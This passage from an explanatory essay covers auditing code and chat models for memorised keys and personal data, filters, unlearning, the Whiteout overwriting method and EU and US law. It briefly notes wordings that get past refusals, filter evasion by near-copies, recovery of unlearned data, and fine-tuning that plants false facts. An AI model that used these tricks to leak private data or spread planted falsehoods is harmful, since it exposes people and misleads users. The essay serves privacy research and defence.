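The word "real" can hide these distinctions. In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) report extracting 1,076 "real" secrets from five code-writing models of 3 to 15 billion weights each. They prompted the models with excerpts from 1,200 public code files, 200 for each of six types of key. As a model generates each token, their method, DESEC, favours tokens that behave like parts of a memorised key. An ordinary search for the most probable strings found 845.

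The researchers counted a secret as real if the service accepted it, or if they found it on GitHub and it was not merely a usage example. This rule excludes documentation samples but includes test-mode keys and revoked keys that are still visible on GitHub. The method extracted Stripe test keys more often than any other type.

Three of the six types, from Google, Tencent and Alibaba, are identifiers for an app or account, and they normally give no access without a matching secret. The total also combines results from five models, so a key that two models output counts twice.

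The 1,076 strings are therefore good evidence of recall but much weaker evidence of danger, and the study doesn't establish how many would have given a thief access to anything.

In a smaller experiment in the same study, which came closer to measuring danger, Nie and colleagues tried eight more types of key, with 100 prompts each. The five models produced 1,139 plausible strings, of which 81 were real by the same rule. Of these, 47 were Stripe keys for actual payments, which Stripe calls "live" to distinguish them from test keys. The label doesn't mean that Stripe still accepts them.

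The study also shows that a model's confidence doesn't distinguish secrets from samples. The first few tokens of real keys usually had low probabilities, but later ones had high probabilities, as if the model had memorised the string. In 100 real Google keys, the token at the tenth step always had a probability above 90%. The researchers trained a small classifier to detect this pattern.

For DeepSeek-Coder, fewer than half of the tokens that the classifier labelled as parts of real secrets actually were. The model had memorised a sample key from documentation for Tencent's cloud service, and its probabilities for the sample looked just like those for a real key. The researchers also extracted few AWS identifiers, although these were the most common of the eight extra types on GitHub. They suspect that the models had memorised Amazon's widely copied sample instead.

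### Phone numbers and email addresses

Contact details require more judgement because no issuer can confirm that a phone number is sensitive. A few dummy values are easy to recognise, such as fictitious 555 numbers and email addresses at example.com, a domain reserved for documentation. Britain and Australia reserve their own phone numbers for use in drama, and a filter built for American numbers would miss them.

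A writer who invents a phone number outside these ranges may pick one that belongs to someone. An auditor therefore shouldn't classify a number as a dummy just because it appears in a sample form.

Role addresses, such as the security, abuse and webmaster addresses at a company's domain, belong to a job rather than a named person. An internet standard from 1997 lists these addresses so that outsiders know where to write. Organisations publish them, like their switchboard numbers, for people to use. An auditor can be fairly confident that a number is corporate data if the organisation itself gives it as a public contact. Appearing beside a company's name isn't enough, because the number could be a private mobile number from a leaked staff list.

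Some contact details don't fit neatly into any category.

A sole trader, such as a plumber working alone, may advertise the same mobile number that friends and family use. The number is personal data under the GDPR, but the plumber wants customers to call it. A chatbot that gives it to a customer is using it as intended, but not if it gives the number to somebody who wants to find out where the plumber lives. Once the plumber retires, the old advertisement is no longer a good reason to give out the number.

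Reassigned phone numbers can mislead an auditor who relies on the training data. Suppose a clinic closes and the phone company later gives its number to a private customer. The page in the training data still lists the number as the clinic's, so the auditor will classify it as corporate data, while the new owner gets calls from patients. The Spanish engineer suspected that something like this had happened with his number.

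Different details about the same public figure need different treatment. A member of parliament's office address is meant to be public. Their home address may also be easy to find, perhaps in a property register or an old newspaper, but under the theory of contextual integrity this doesn't make it acceptable for a chatbot to give it to anyone who asks. Fame increases the danger because more people may want to go to the person's home.

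### A decision procedure

An auditor can sort a model's output by asking six questions in order:

| Question | How to check | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string have the right format? | Run a pattern-matching tool | Drop it |
| Was it in the training data, and did the model recall it? | Search the training data and test for cues | Record it separately as a guess or an invention |
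| Does it belong to a person or an organisation? | Compare it with reserved ranges and known samples | Count it as a dummy string |
| Is it private in its setting? | Find out who published it and for what purpose | Count it as public |
| Is it still usable? | Ask the issuer about a key, or look for recent records of a contact detail | Count it as expired, but still consider harm |
| Would releasing it cause harm? | Consider what it opens, or whom it reaches | Count it as low risk |

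The checks that take the least effort come first. A computer can answer the first question, and most of the second, for millions of strings, but a person has to judge whether a number is private in its setting. If an auditor doesn't know an answer, the string should go into an "unresolved" group. Treating it as harmless would make the model look safer simply because the auditor had little information.

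Even if the answer to the fifth question is "no", an expired string can still cause harm. A former home address may lead a stalker to the new residents or to neighbours who know where the person went.

Under this procedure, an auditor can't drop every string that belongs to a company. Corporate data is usually published on purpose, but companies also have private phone lines, access codes and internal web addresses. In the bank's public code, Demir and colleagues found internal service addresses as well as keys. Such an address isn't personal data and doesn't give access to anything on its own, but an attacker can use it to work out where to look. The question about setting therefore applies to organisations as well as to people.

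Dummy strings are still useful to an auditor. Training works the same way on a documentation sample as on a live key, so a model that recites a long sample can store a random string of that length. Canaries are dummy strings too, and they provide the strongest test of memorisation. Deleting every dummy before measuring recall would discard this evidence. However, a famous sample may appear on thousands of pages, so reciting it doesn't show that the model would also store a key from a single page.

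### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 outputs from a model and finds that 200 of them each contain one string in the format of a phone number or an access key. All 200 strings are different. If the auditor went by format alone, they would report that 2% of outputs leak sensitive data.

The auditor searches the training data and tests for cues, and concludes that the model recalled 60 of the strings. Of these, 25 are dummy strings, such as sample keys and fictitious numbers, and 20 are corporate data, mainly switchboard numbers. Ten are public office lines of named people, such as local councillors, which are personal data but are meant for the public to call. The remaining five are four private phone numbers and one live key.

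| What the auditor counts | Strings | Share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Strings in the right format | 200 | 2% |
| Memorised strings | 60 | 0.6% |
| Memorised strings, without dummies | 35 | 0.35% |
| The same, without corporate data | 15 | 0.15% |
| The same, without public office lines | 5 | 0.05% |

The rate is now a fortieth of the original figure, although the model hasn't changed. The 0.6% measures the model's ability to recall strings of this kind, and the 0.05% measures how often it released something sensitive. A reader who sees only one of these figures could easily mistake it for the other.

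The reported rate also depends on the denominator. The five sensitive strings make up 0.05% of all outputs but 8% of the memorised strings. An audit should therefore publish the raw counts, which would also have prevented the confusion over Gemma 2's 0.00026%.

Because five is a small count, chance alone could easily produce two sensitive strings or ten if the auditor repeated the exercise with 10,000 new outputs. The 95% range for the true rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.12%. Sorting mistakes can also change the count. If two of the 20 "corporate" numbers were actually the private mobiles of former employees, the number of sensitive strings would rise from five to seven, an increase of 40%.

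The audit should list the 140 strings that the model invented rather than recalled under a separate heading, because an invented phone number can still belong to a real person.

A low rate also doesn't guarantee low harm. The four private numbers could each expose one person to unwanted calls, while the key might give access to nothing or to a whole company's records. If the 10,000 outputs came from ordinary use, a chatbot that produced a million answers a day would release about 500 sensitive strings daily at this rate. If they came from an extraction attack, the rate is little help in estimating what ordinary users would see.

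### Checking strings safely

The way to find out whether a key is live is to present it to the service that issued it, which can be almost harmless if the request does nothing else. Demir and colleagues used requests that require a valid key but change nothing. For AWS, they only looked up which account the key belonged to. They recorded the status code, which shows whether the service accepted the key, and did not inspect or store the rest of the reply. They also reviewed the scanner's checking code before enabling it.

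Tracing which repositories a GitHub key could reach went further than this, because it meant using the key to look around an account. An auditor of a language model rarely needs to do that. Giving the key to the issuer is safer, because the issuer can look up the key's permissions without logging in as the owner and can cancel it immediately. Some cloud providers already disable keys automatically when they learn of a leak.

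During the follow-up checks, Alibaba, Twilio and the payment service RazorPay appear to have blocked the researchers' computer. A blocked request can look like a rejected key, so an auditor who counts every failure as a revoked key may miss some live ones.

Searching for a string can also leak it, because an auditor who types a private number or key into a public search engine gives another company a copy. Searching the training data on the auditor's own computer avoids this. Calling a number to see who answers is worse, because it causes the intrusion the audit is supposed to measure.

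The auditor should delete the strings after classifying them and keep only the counts. Replacing each string with a hash, a scrambled code that can't be directly reversed, protects long random keys but not phone numbers. There are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, and a computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. When Demir and colleagues searched older copies of websites for the same keys, they used only the first 15 characters of each. Their warning emails contained only part of the key, in case the wrong person read them.

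Notifying people is also hard. The researchers sent 9,746 notification emails, mostly to role addresses and general "info" addresses, and 58% bounced. They still reached about 71% of the affected websites. Of the 70 people who replied personally, 39 had not known about the exposure.

Within two weeks, the number of keys visible on the websites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706. But the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865, and 660 were still valid after almost six months. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without cancelling it. Deletion doesn't protect a key that a model has memorised, because the copy in the weights remains usable until the owner cancels the key.

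If the audit finds a private phone number, the auditor can tell the developer, who can tell the number's owner. The carrier can't cancel the number without cutting off the owner, so the owner's only complete remedy is to get a new number and give it to everyone who had the old one.

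## Blocking or removing stored data after training

The owner of a leaked key can make it useless without the model developer's help. The owner creates a new key with the service that issued the old one, puts it into the programs that need it and cancels the old one, which can take a few minutes. The model may still output the old key, but the service will reject it, whether it comes from that model, a web page or another company's model.

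Cancelling a key doesn't undo what a thief has already done with it, so the owner should also check the service's records of its use. The bigger problem is that owners often don't cancel their keys, as Demir and colleagues found when they warned website owners. A developer who finds a live key in a model's output should therefore tell the issuer before trying to block or remove it from the model.

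People cannot change their birth date, and they can change their home address only by moving. When a model has memorised such data, a remedy has to change either the model or the output that reaches its users.

### Refusals and output filters

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for a private person's address. But the address stays in the weights, and users have repeatedly found wordings that make models answer requests they would normally refuse.

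An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's text before the user sees it. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, for example, has an option to block suggestions when about 150 characters match public code. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a stricter filter to test how much filtering can achieve.

Before the model adds a token, their filter checks whether that token would complete a run of, say, ten tokens that appears in the training data. If so, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model has to choose another. For speed, the researchers stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored run but occasionally flags one that isn't there. For the 800-gigabyte Pile, a table of all ten-token runs took up 40.5 gigabytes, and a table of only the repeated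 ones took up 1.6.

The filter stopped exact copies, but the models produced near-copies instead. They changed the punctuation or spacing, misspelled a word or wrote "&" for "and", then continued the memorised text. Some ordinary prompts led to near-copies without any attempt to get round the filter.

Ippolito and colleagues also measured near-copying without a filter, counting a continuation as a near-copy if it shared enough word sequences with the original. In the worst case, they found twice as many memorised passages this way as with exact matching, although they warn that a human reader might not consider all of them copies.

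A near-copy of a short string can still reveal the original. If a filter blocks the last digit of a memorised phone number, the model will output a different one. The resulting number may belong to a stranger, and anyone who suspects the substitution has only nine others to try. A secret key with one wrong character won't work, but if a thief knows which character is wrong and each character is one of 64 symbols, there are only 63 alternatives.

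A filter designed for phone numbers could ignore spaces and punctuation when it compares strings. It would need a list of the numbers to protect, and that list would be a directory of private numbers. Blocking every string in the format of a phone number avoids the need for a list but also blocks public numbers, such as a hospital's switchboard.

Unlike changes to the weights, filters can also catch a number that a chatbot has found on the web, which may be how chatbots got the numbers in some of the 2026 phone-number cases. But filters work only if whoever runs the model keeps them on, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without one.

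### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The surest way is to delete the data and train the model again from the beginning, but this costs too much to repeat for every request. Most methods fine-tune the finished model instead. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the loss on the text to forget

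Each training step raises the loss on the unwanted text, making that text less probable. The loss has no upper limit, because −log p keeps growing as the probability p approaches zero. Training therefore has no natural stopping point, and further steps can keep damaging the model. A later method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats the unwanted text as an answer that the model should avoid.

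*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people can often recover data that unlearning was supposed to remove. In earlier studies, researchers did so by rephrasing the question, training the model a little more on related text or altering its internal activity. Quantisation, which rounds the weights so that a model needs less memory, can also bring the data back. Users quantise models routinely, so the data could return without anyone attacking the model.

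According to Ha and colleagues, this happens because unlearning tends to suppress the visible traces of the data without removing its influence on the weights. Duan and colleagues' noise experiment fits this explanation, since small random changes to the weights brought back passages that a model seemed to have lost.

Removal can also damage the rest of the model. Models store different facts in overlapping sets of weights, so trying to remove one person's address can harm both related and unrelated knowledge. Some researchers try to limit the damage by first finding the parts of the model that hold the unwanted fact. This is difficult in a large model, and the developer has to repeat the search whenever the model changes.

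### Overwriting a value with Whiteout

Whiteout, which Ha and colleagues developed at the University of Chicago, replaces a true value with a false one. They argue that a model can safely store the fact that a person exists and the fact that a street exists, as long as it doesn't link the person to the street.

Suppose a judge asks a developer to stop a model from giving out the judge's home address. The developer makes up a false address by combining a common house number and street name with a real city, then uses an address checker to confirm that it doesn't exist. The model itself writes about ten differently worded statements that the judge lives there, and the developer trains the model on them with ordinary fine-tuning. A false email address uses an invalid domain, and a false birth date is another valid date. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the examples must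 include matching reasoning.

The method relies on the fact that probabilities can't add up to more than one:

Pr(true value) ≤ 1 − Pr(false value)

If overwriting trains a model to give a false address a probability of 99.9%, the true address can have at most 0.1%. The loss on the false address can't fall below zero, so this training, unlike gradient ascent, has a natural stopping point. This limit alone doesn't make the true address safe, because 0.1% would still be far above chance. In one model, overwriting a protected birth date reduced the probability of the true month from 99% to 0.14%, and those of the true day and year from 100% to nearly zero.

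#### Results on seven models

Ha and colleagues tested six open models with 3 to 20 billion weights, from Meta, Microsoft, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and OpenAI's commercial GPT-4o-mini. Their tests covered 21 public figures and 29 invented people. For each protected value, they collected 100 answers by asking ten questions in ten separate sessions. They counted an email or home address as leaked even if up to four characters were wrong.

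Before the change, the open models gave the true value in at least 88% of answers. Afterwards, they never gave it, even when the question described the person indirectly. The researchers also tried to overwrite four birthdays and two addresses of public buildings in GPT-4o-mini, at a cost of about $0.14 each, and the model stopped giving any of them. They couldn't test private home addresses on it because it already refused to give them.

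In an experiment on Meta's Llama 3.2, ten false examples were enough to overwrite a value taught with up to 1,000 true examples. Overwriting a value taught with 10,000 true examples took 100 false ones.

The researchers compared Whiteout with gradient ascent, NPO and fine-tuning the model to refuse. They ran each alternative in a mild version, meant to preserve the model's abilities, and a strong version, meant to block every leak. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2, with benchmark scores as percentages of correct answers:

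| Method | True value withheld | PIQA (everyday physics) | ARC-Easy (school science) | ARC-Challenge (harder science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 71 | 79 | 68 |
| Whiteout | 100% | 71 | 78 | 71 |
| Gradient ascent, mild | 0% | 65 | 78 | 68 |
| Gradient ascent, strong | 100% | 32 | 75 | 65 |
| NPO, mild | 33% | 59 | 76 | 65 |
| NPO, strong | 100% | 53 | 29 | 28 |
| Refusal, mild | 0% | 68 | 79 | 70 |
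| Refusal, strong | 100% | 2 | 66 | 55 |

Guessing would earn about 50% on PIQA. The refusal-trained model's 2% suggests that it had learned to decline almost everything.

However, the comparison favours Whiteout. Developers usually combine unlearning with a retain set, which is other text that helps the model keep its abilities. Ha and colleagues used no retain set for any method, and they acknowledge that one can improve the results of unlearning. The table shows that Whiteout works without a retain set, but it does not show that unlearning has to ruin a model when developers use one.

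Ten kinds of attack on three of the models all failed to recover a protected value. In some attacks, the attacker could change the weights and knew the exact false examples. No successes in 500 answers, 100 for each of five protected values, is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%, or higher if answers about the same person tend to agree.

The largest test protected 500 people's data at once. Google's Gemma 3 lost about three percentage points on each benchmark, while the other two models changed less or improved slightly. A popular chatbot could receive far more than 500 requests for such protection.

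Whiteout has been tried only on birth dates, email addresses and home addresses, not on phone numbers or keys. It assumes that the true value is no longer on the web, since a chatbot with a search tool could otherwise find it.

#### Consistent answers and true ones

Ha and colleagues motivate their work with a leakage test on Llama 3.2. They asked the model for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures and told it not to search the internet. They report "regurgitation" rates of 100% for birthdays, 58% for email addresses and 54% for home addresses.

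The last two figures measure how often the model gave a consistent answer. The researchers don't report how many of those email and home addresses were true. A model can repeat the same invented address many times, so these figures are not evidence that more than half of the addresses leaked. The birthday figure measures how often the model gave a precise date. The researchers did check birthdays against Wikipedia for the main experiments, but famous people's birthdays on Wikipedia are already public.

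This also affects the evidence for Whiteout. If a model gave varying or nonsensical email or home addresses, the researchers first trained it to give an invented one, to create a link that would be hard to break, and then overwrote that address. But a link from recent fine-tuning may behave differently from one formed in pretraining, so the results for birthdays are the better guide to real memorised data.

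#### The cost of teaching a model falsehoods

A model treated with Whiteout gives a plausible false answer that the user has no reason to doubt, whereas a refusal would tell the user that the answer is missing. This may be acceptable for a judge's home address, which strangers rarely have a good reason to ask for. It is worse for a birth date, because a biographer or genealogist might copy the false date in good faith.

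The false value may itself be personal data. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) argues that an invented statement about a person can count as personal data under the GDPR, depending on whether it appears fictional or factual. The article discusses a complaint about ChatGPT, which had falsely stated that a Norwegian man murdered two of his children. A false birth date is far less harmful and is created in response to the person's request, but Whiteout deliberately makes it look factual. A developer using Whiteout could therefore satisfy a deletion request by creating inaccurate data about the same person.

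False values can also affect other people. Ha and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing home addresses that don't exist. This would be harder with phone numbers, because an invented number outside the reserved ranges may belong to somebody.

Training a model on false facts about some people may also lead it to give false facts about others. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on false accusations against some mothers, it accused other mothers too. Ha and colleagues found that their models still correctly answered questions about the work and education of five famous people. However, the reasoning benchmarks couldn't show whether the models now gave wrong birth dates for people who had made no request.

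The same technique can also insert false information that nobody requested. With only five false examples, the researchers changed the answers two models gave for the address of the White House and the start date of the First World War. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected some such attempts, but nobody can stop people from doing this to a model they have downloaded. A developer would also need to verify who is making each request, which Ha and colleagues leave to future work.

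### When protecting one person exposes another

Removing one person's data can make a model reveal another person's, even if the developer retrains the model without the removed data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with email addresses from the Enron collection inserted, each once. They gave the model 25,000 short prompts of ordinary web text and counted the inserted addresses that appeared in its output.

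Researchers removed the addresses that a fine-tuned model had produced from the training data, then fine-tuned the original model again. The new model produced different addresses. They had to repeat this four times before the same prompts produced no more addresses. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether chance differences between training runs could explain this, they retrained five models on the unchanged data. These produced fewer new addresses than the models trained with addresses removed.

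The newly exposed addresses were already relatively probable in the first model. The most probable address may have kept others out of the output. Under greedy decoding, once the model stops producing that address, the next most probable one can take its place.

Adding people's data can have a similar effect. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from a tenth to all of them. As they added more addresses, the number from the first tenth that appeared in the output rose from 5 to 39 with sampling, but only from 3 to 4 with greedy decoding.

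Some of this increase could come from guessing, because a model given more of a company's addresses learns how the company builds them from names.

The researchers also found 177 addresses that a model didn't reveal soon after seeing them, but that became extractable after it trained on similar text. When they repeated the later training without text that shared names with those addresses, only 10 became extractable. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer list could therefore make personal data from pretraining extractable.

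These experiments used small models and one kind of personal data, and the researchers removed addresses only by retraining. They didn't test methods that make a finished model forget, and Whiteout might behave differently because it replaces the true value with a false one. Still, a developer who checks only whether the requested address is gone could miss a new leak, so the whole audit needs repeating after each round of removals.

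### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

The GDPR lets people ask an organisation to show them their personal data, correct it and, in some circumstances, delete it. These rights cover a trained model only if its weights contain personal data, and people dispute whether weights that can yield such data also contain it. If they do, a developer may have to change the model to meet a request, rather than deal only with chat logs and outputs. The dispute matters little for a company's access keys, which are often not personal data and which the company can cancel anyway.

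#### Hamburg's view

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), concludes that language models store no personal data. A model splits an invented name such as Mia Müller into fragments like "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record the links between these fragments. The EU's highest court has treated exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they relate to a particular person. The paper argues that neither the fragments nor the links between them relate to a particular person.

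It follows that nobody can demand deletion from the model itself, although people keep their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A company may also use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully, because the developer is responsible for the violation.

The argument from fragments would also imply that a printed address isn't personal data, since its letters identify someone only through their order. A model that reliably gives the right ten digits after someone's name has in some form stored their order. A person who asks for deletion cares about one number, and a model may reproduce that number exactly while having lost nearly everything else. This can happen even though, as Hamburg points out, no key can restore a model's whole training set the way a key restores an encrypted file.

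Hamburg also argues that extraction attacks don't settle whether a model stores personal data. A match may be a coincidence, and the law considers only means of identification that are legal and don't take disproportionate effort. According to the paper, attacks require expertise, money and access to the training data to check the results. The $200 that Nasr and colleagues spent on their ChatGPT attack covered the queries but not the specialists' time.

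A stalker can call a phone number to check that it is real, without the training data that researchers need to prove a model memorised it. GPT-3 also reproduced a training example without any attack, in samples that OpenAI had published.

#### The European Data Protection Board's view

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, in mathematical form, and that regulators must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. Under the opinion, a model designed to provide personal data from its training set cannot count as anonymous.

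Other models count as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting their personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time, available technology and who has access. A model that anyone can download may therefore need tougher tests than one that only a company's employees can use.

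An average leak rate isn't enough to show that a model meets this standard. Google found no personal data in the memorised output from 700,000 passages it tested on Gemini 2.5, but that is weak evidence about any particular person. The EDPB also notes that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. If a regulator can't confirm from a developer's documents that the model is anonymous, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

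The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) acknowledges that an output filter may reduce the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries without affecting the likelihood of extracting it directly from the model. A filter alone is therefore unlikely to be enough for a model with public weights.

The opinion also differs from Hamburg on unlawful training. If personal data remains in the model, a company that uses it should have properly checked whether the developer broke the law. If the developer has made the model anonymous and running it involves no personal data, the earlier violation shouldn't affect its later use.

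#### Disclosure under US law

*LLMs Are Not Databases*, a 2026 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that under US law, liability usually arises when somebody discloses, misuses or fails to protect identifiable information, not from statistical patterns in a model's weights. Federal privacy laws apply to particular organisations and activities. The health privacy law HIPAA, for instance, covers healthcare providers and insurers, so a hospital whose chatbot reveals a patient's records may break it. A developer outside the health system generally doesn't break it just by training a model on web pages that mention illnesses.

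This is a reasonable account of federal law, but ICLE understates how much models memorise. Carlini and colleagues confirmed that 0.1% of GPT-2's outputs were memorised, but they had inspected only a small share of the outputs. ICLE treats that figure as the overall rate. It also describes phone numbers as highly predictable text, even though the digits, unlike the format, are mostly unpredictable.

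ICLE's claim that California's privacy law doesn't expressly treat weights as personal information is also doubtful. A 2024 amendment, AB 1008, lists AI systems that can output personal information among the formats in which such information can exist.

#### Which test results would be decisive

Applied to the same test results, the three positions lead to different conclusions:

| Test result | Hamburg | EDPB | ICLE, on US law |
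|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists with the training data extract a private address in a costly attack | The weights contain no personal data | It depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such an attack | The weights alone create no liability |
| An ordinary question brings out the address from the weights | The output is personal data, but the weights are not | The model is not anonymous | There may be liability, depending on who disclosed the address and in what setting |
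| All known attacks fail | The weights contain no personal data | This is evidence of resistance to those attacks only | There is no disclosure to create liability |

Hamburg's main conclusion rests on what tokens are, so no extraction result would change it. A lawful attack that took little effort would weaken only Hamburg's second argument. Under the EDPB's test, a single extraction by ordinary means can show that a model isn't anonymous, but failed attacks can't prove that it is, however many there are. ICLE treats evidence of an actual disclosure as decisive.

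The EDPB's approach fits the experiments best, because models store some strings and not others, and how easily a string can be extracted depends on who is trying. It is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can test a model on every person in its training data. Whiteout's results, for example, would count as evidence that particular attacks can't recover a particular address, but a regulator would still have to consider other attacks, other people and the false address that replaced the true one.

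#### Rulings and guidance since 2024

Later statements from regulators and researchers lean towards the EDPB's view. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, and opened a public consultation on the problem. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some models do store personal data. The choice of view also affects companies that use other developers' models. *Do LLMs actually store data?*, from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that if personal data could be extracted from such a model, the company would have to put considerable effort into examining how the developer trained it.

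The EDPB's later *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, recommends that developers exclude websites that typically contain certain kinds of personal data, filter what they collect, and record the date of collection. The date could help a developer recognise an outdated phone number. These measures do not remove data that a model has already memorised.

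Hamburg noted in 2024 that the EU's highest court had not ruled on whether language models store personal data, and the question still appears to be open. Like Company v Google, a copyright case now before the court, touches on a related question. In November 2026, the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* advised the court that training a language model involves reproducing protected works, but that the questions about training were inadmissible because they were hypothetical in this case. A copyright ruling wouldn't settle the privacy dispute, because the legal test for copying a work differs from the test for holding information about a person.

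The GDPR may change. The privacy group noyb reports in *AI* that EU member states have approved an amendment that it believes creates "massive loopholes" for AI companies. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), which introduces a law professor's essay on training data, still described the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, as a proposal in November.
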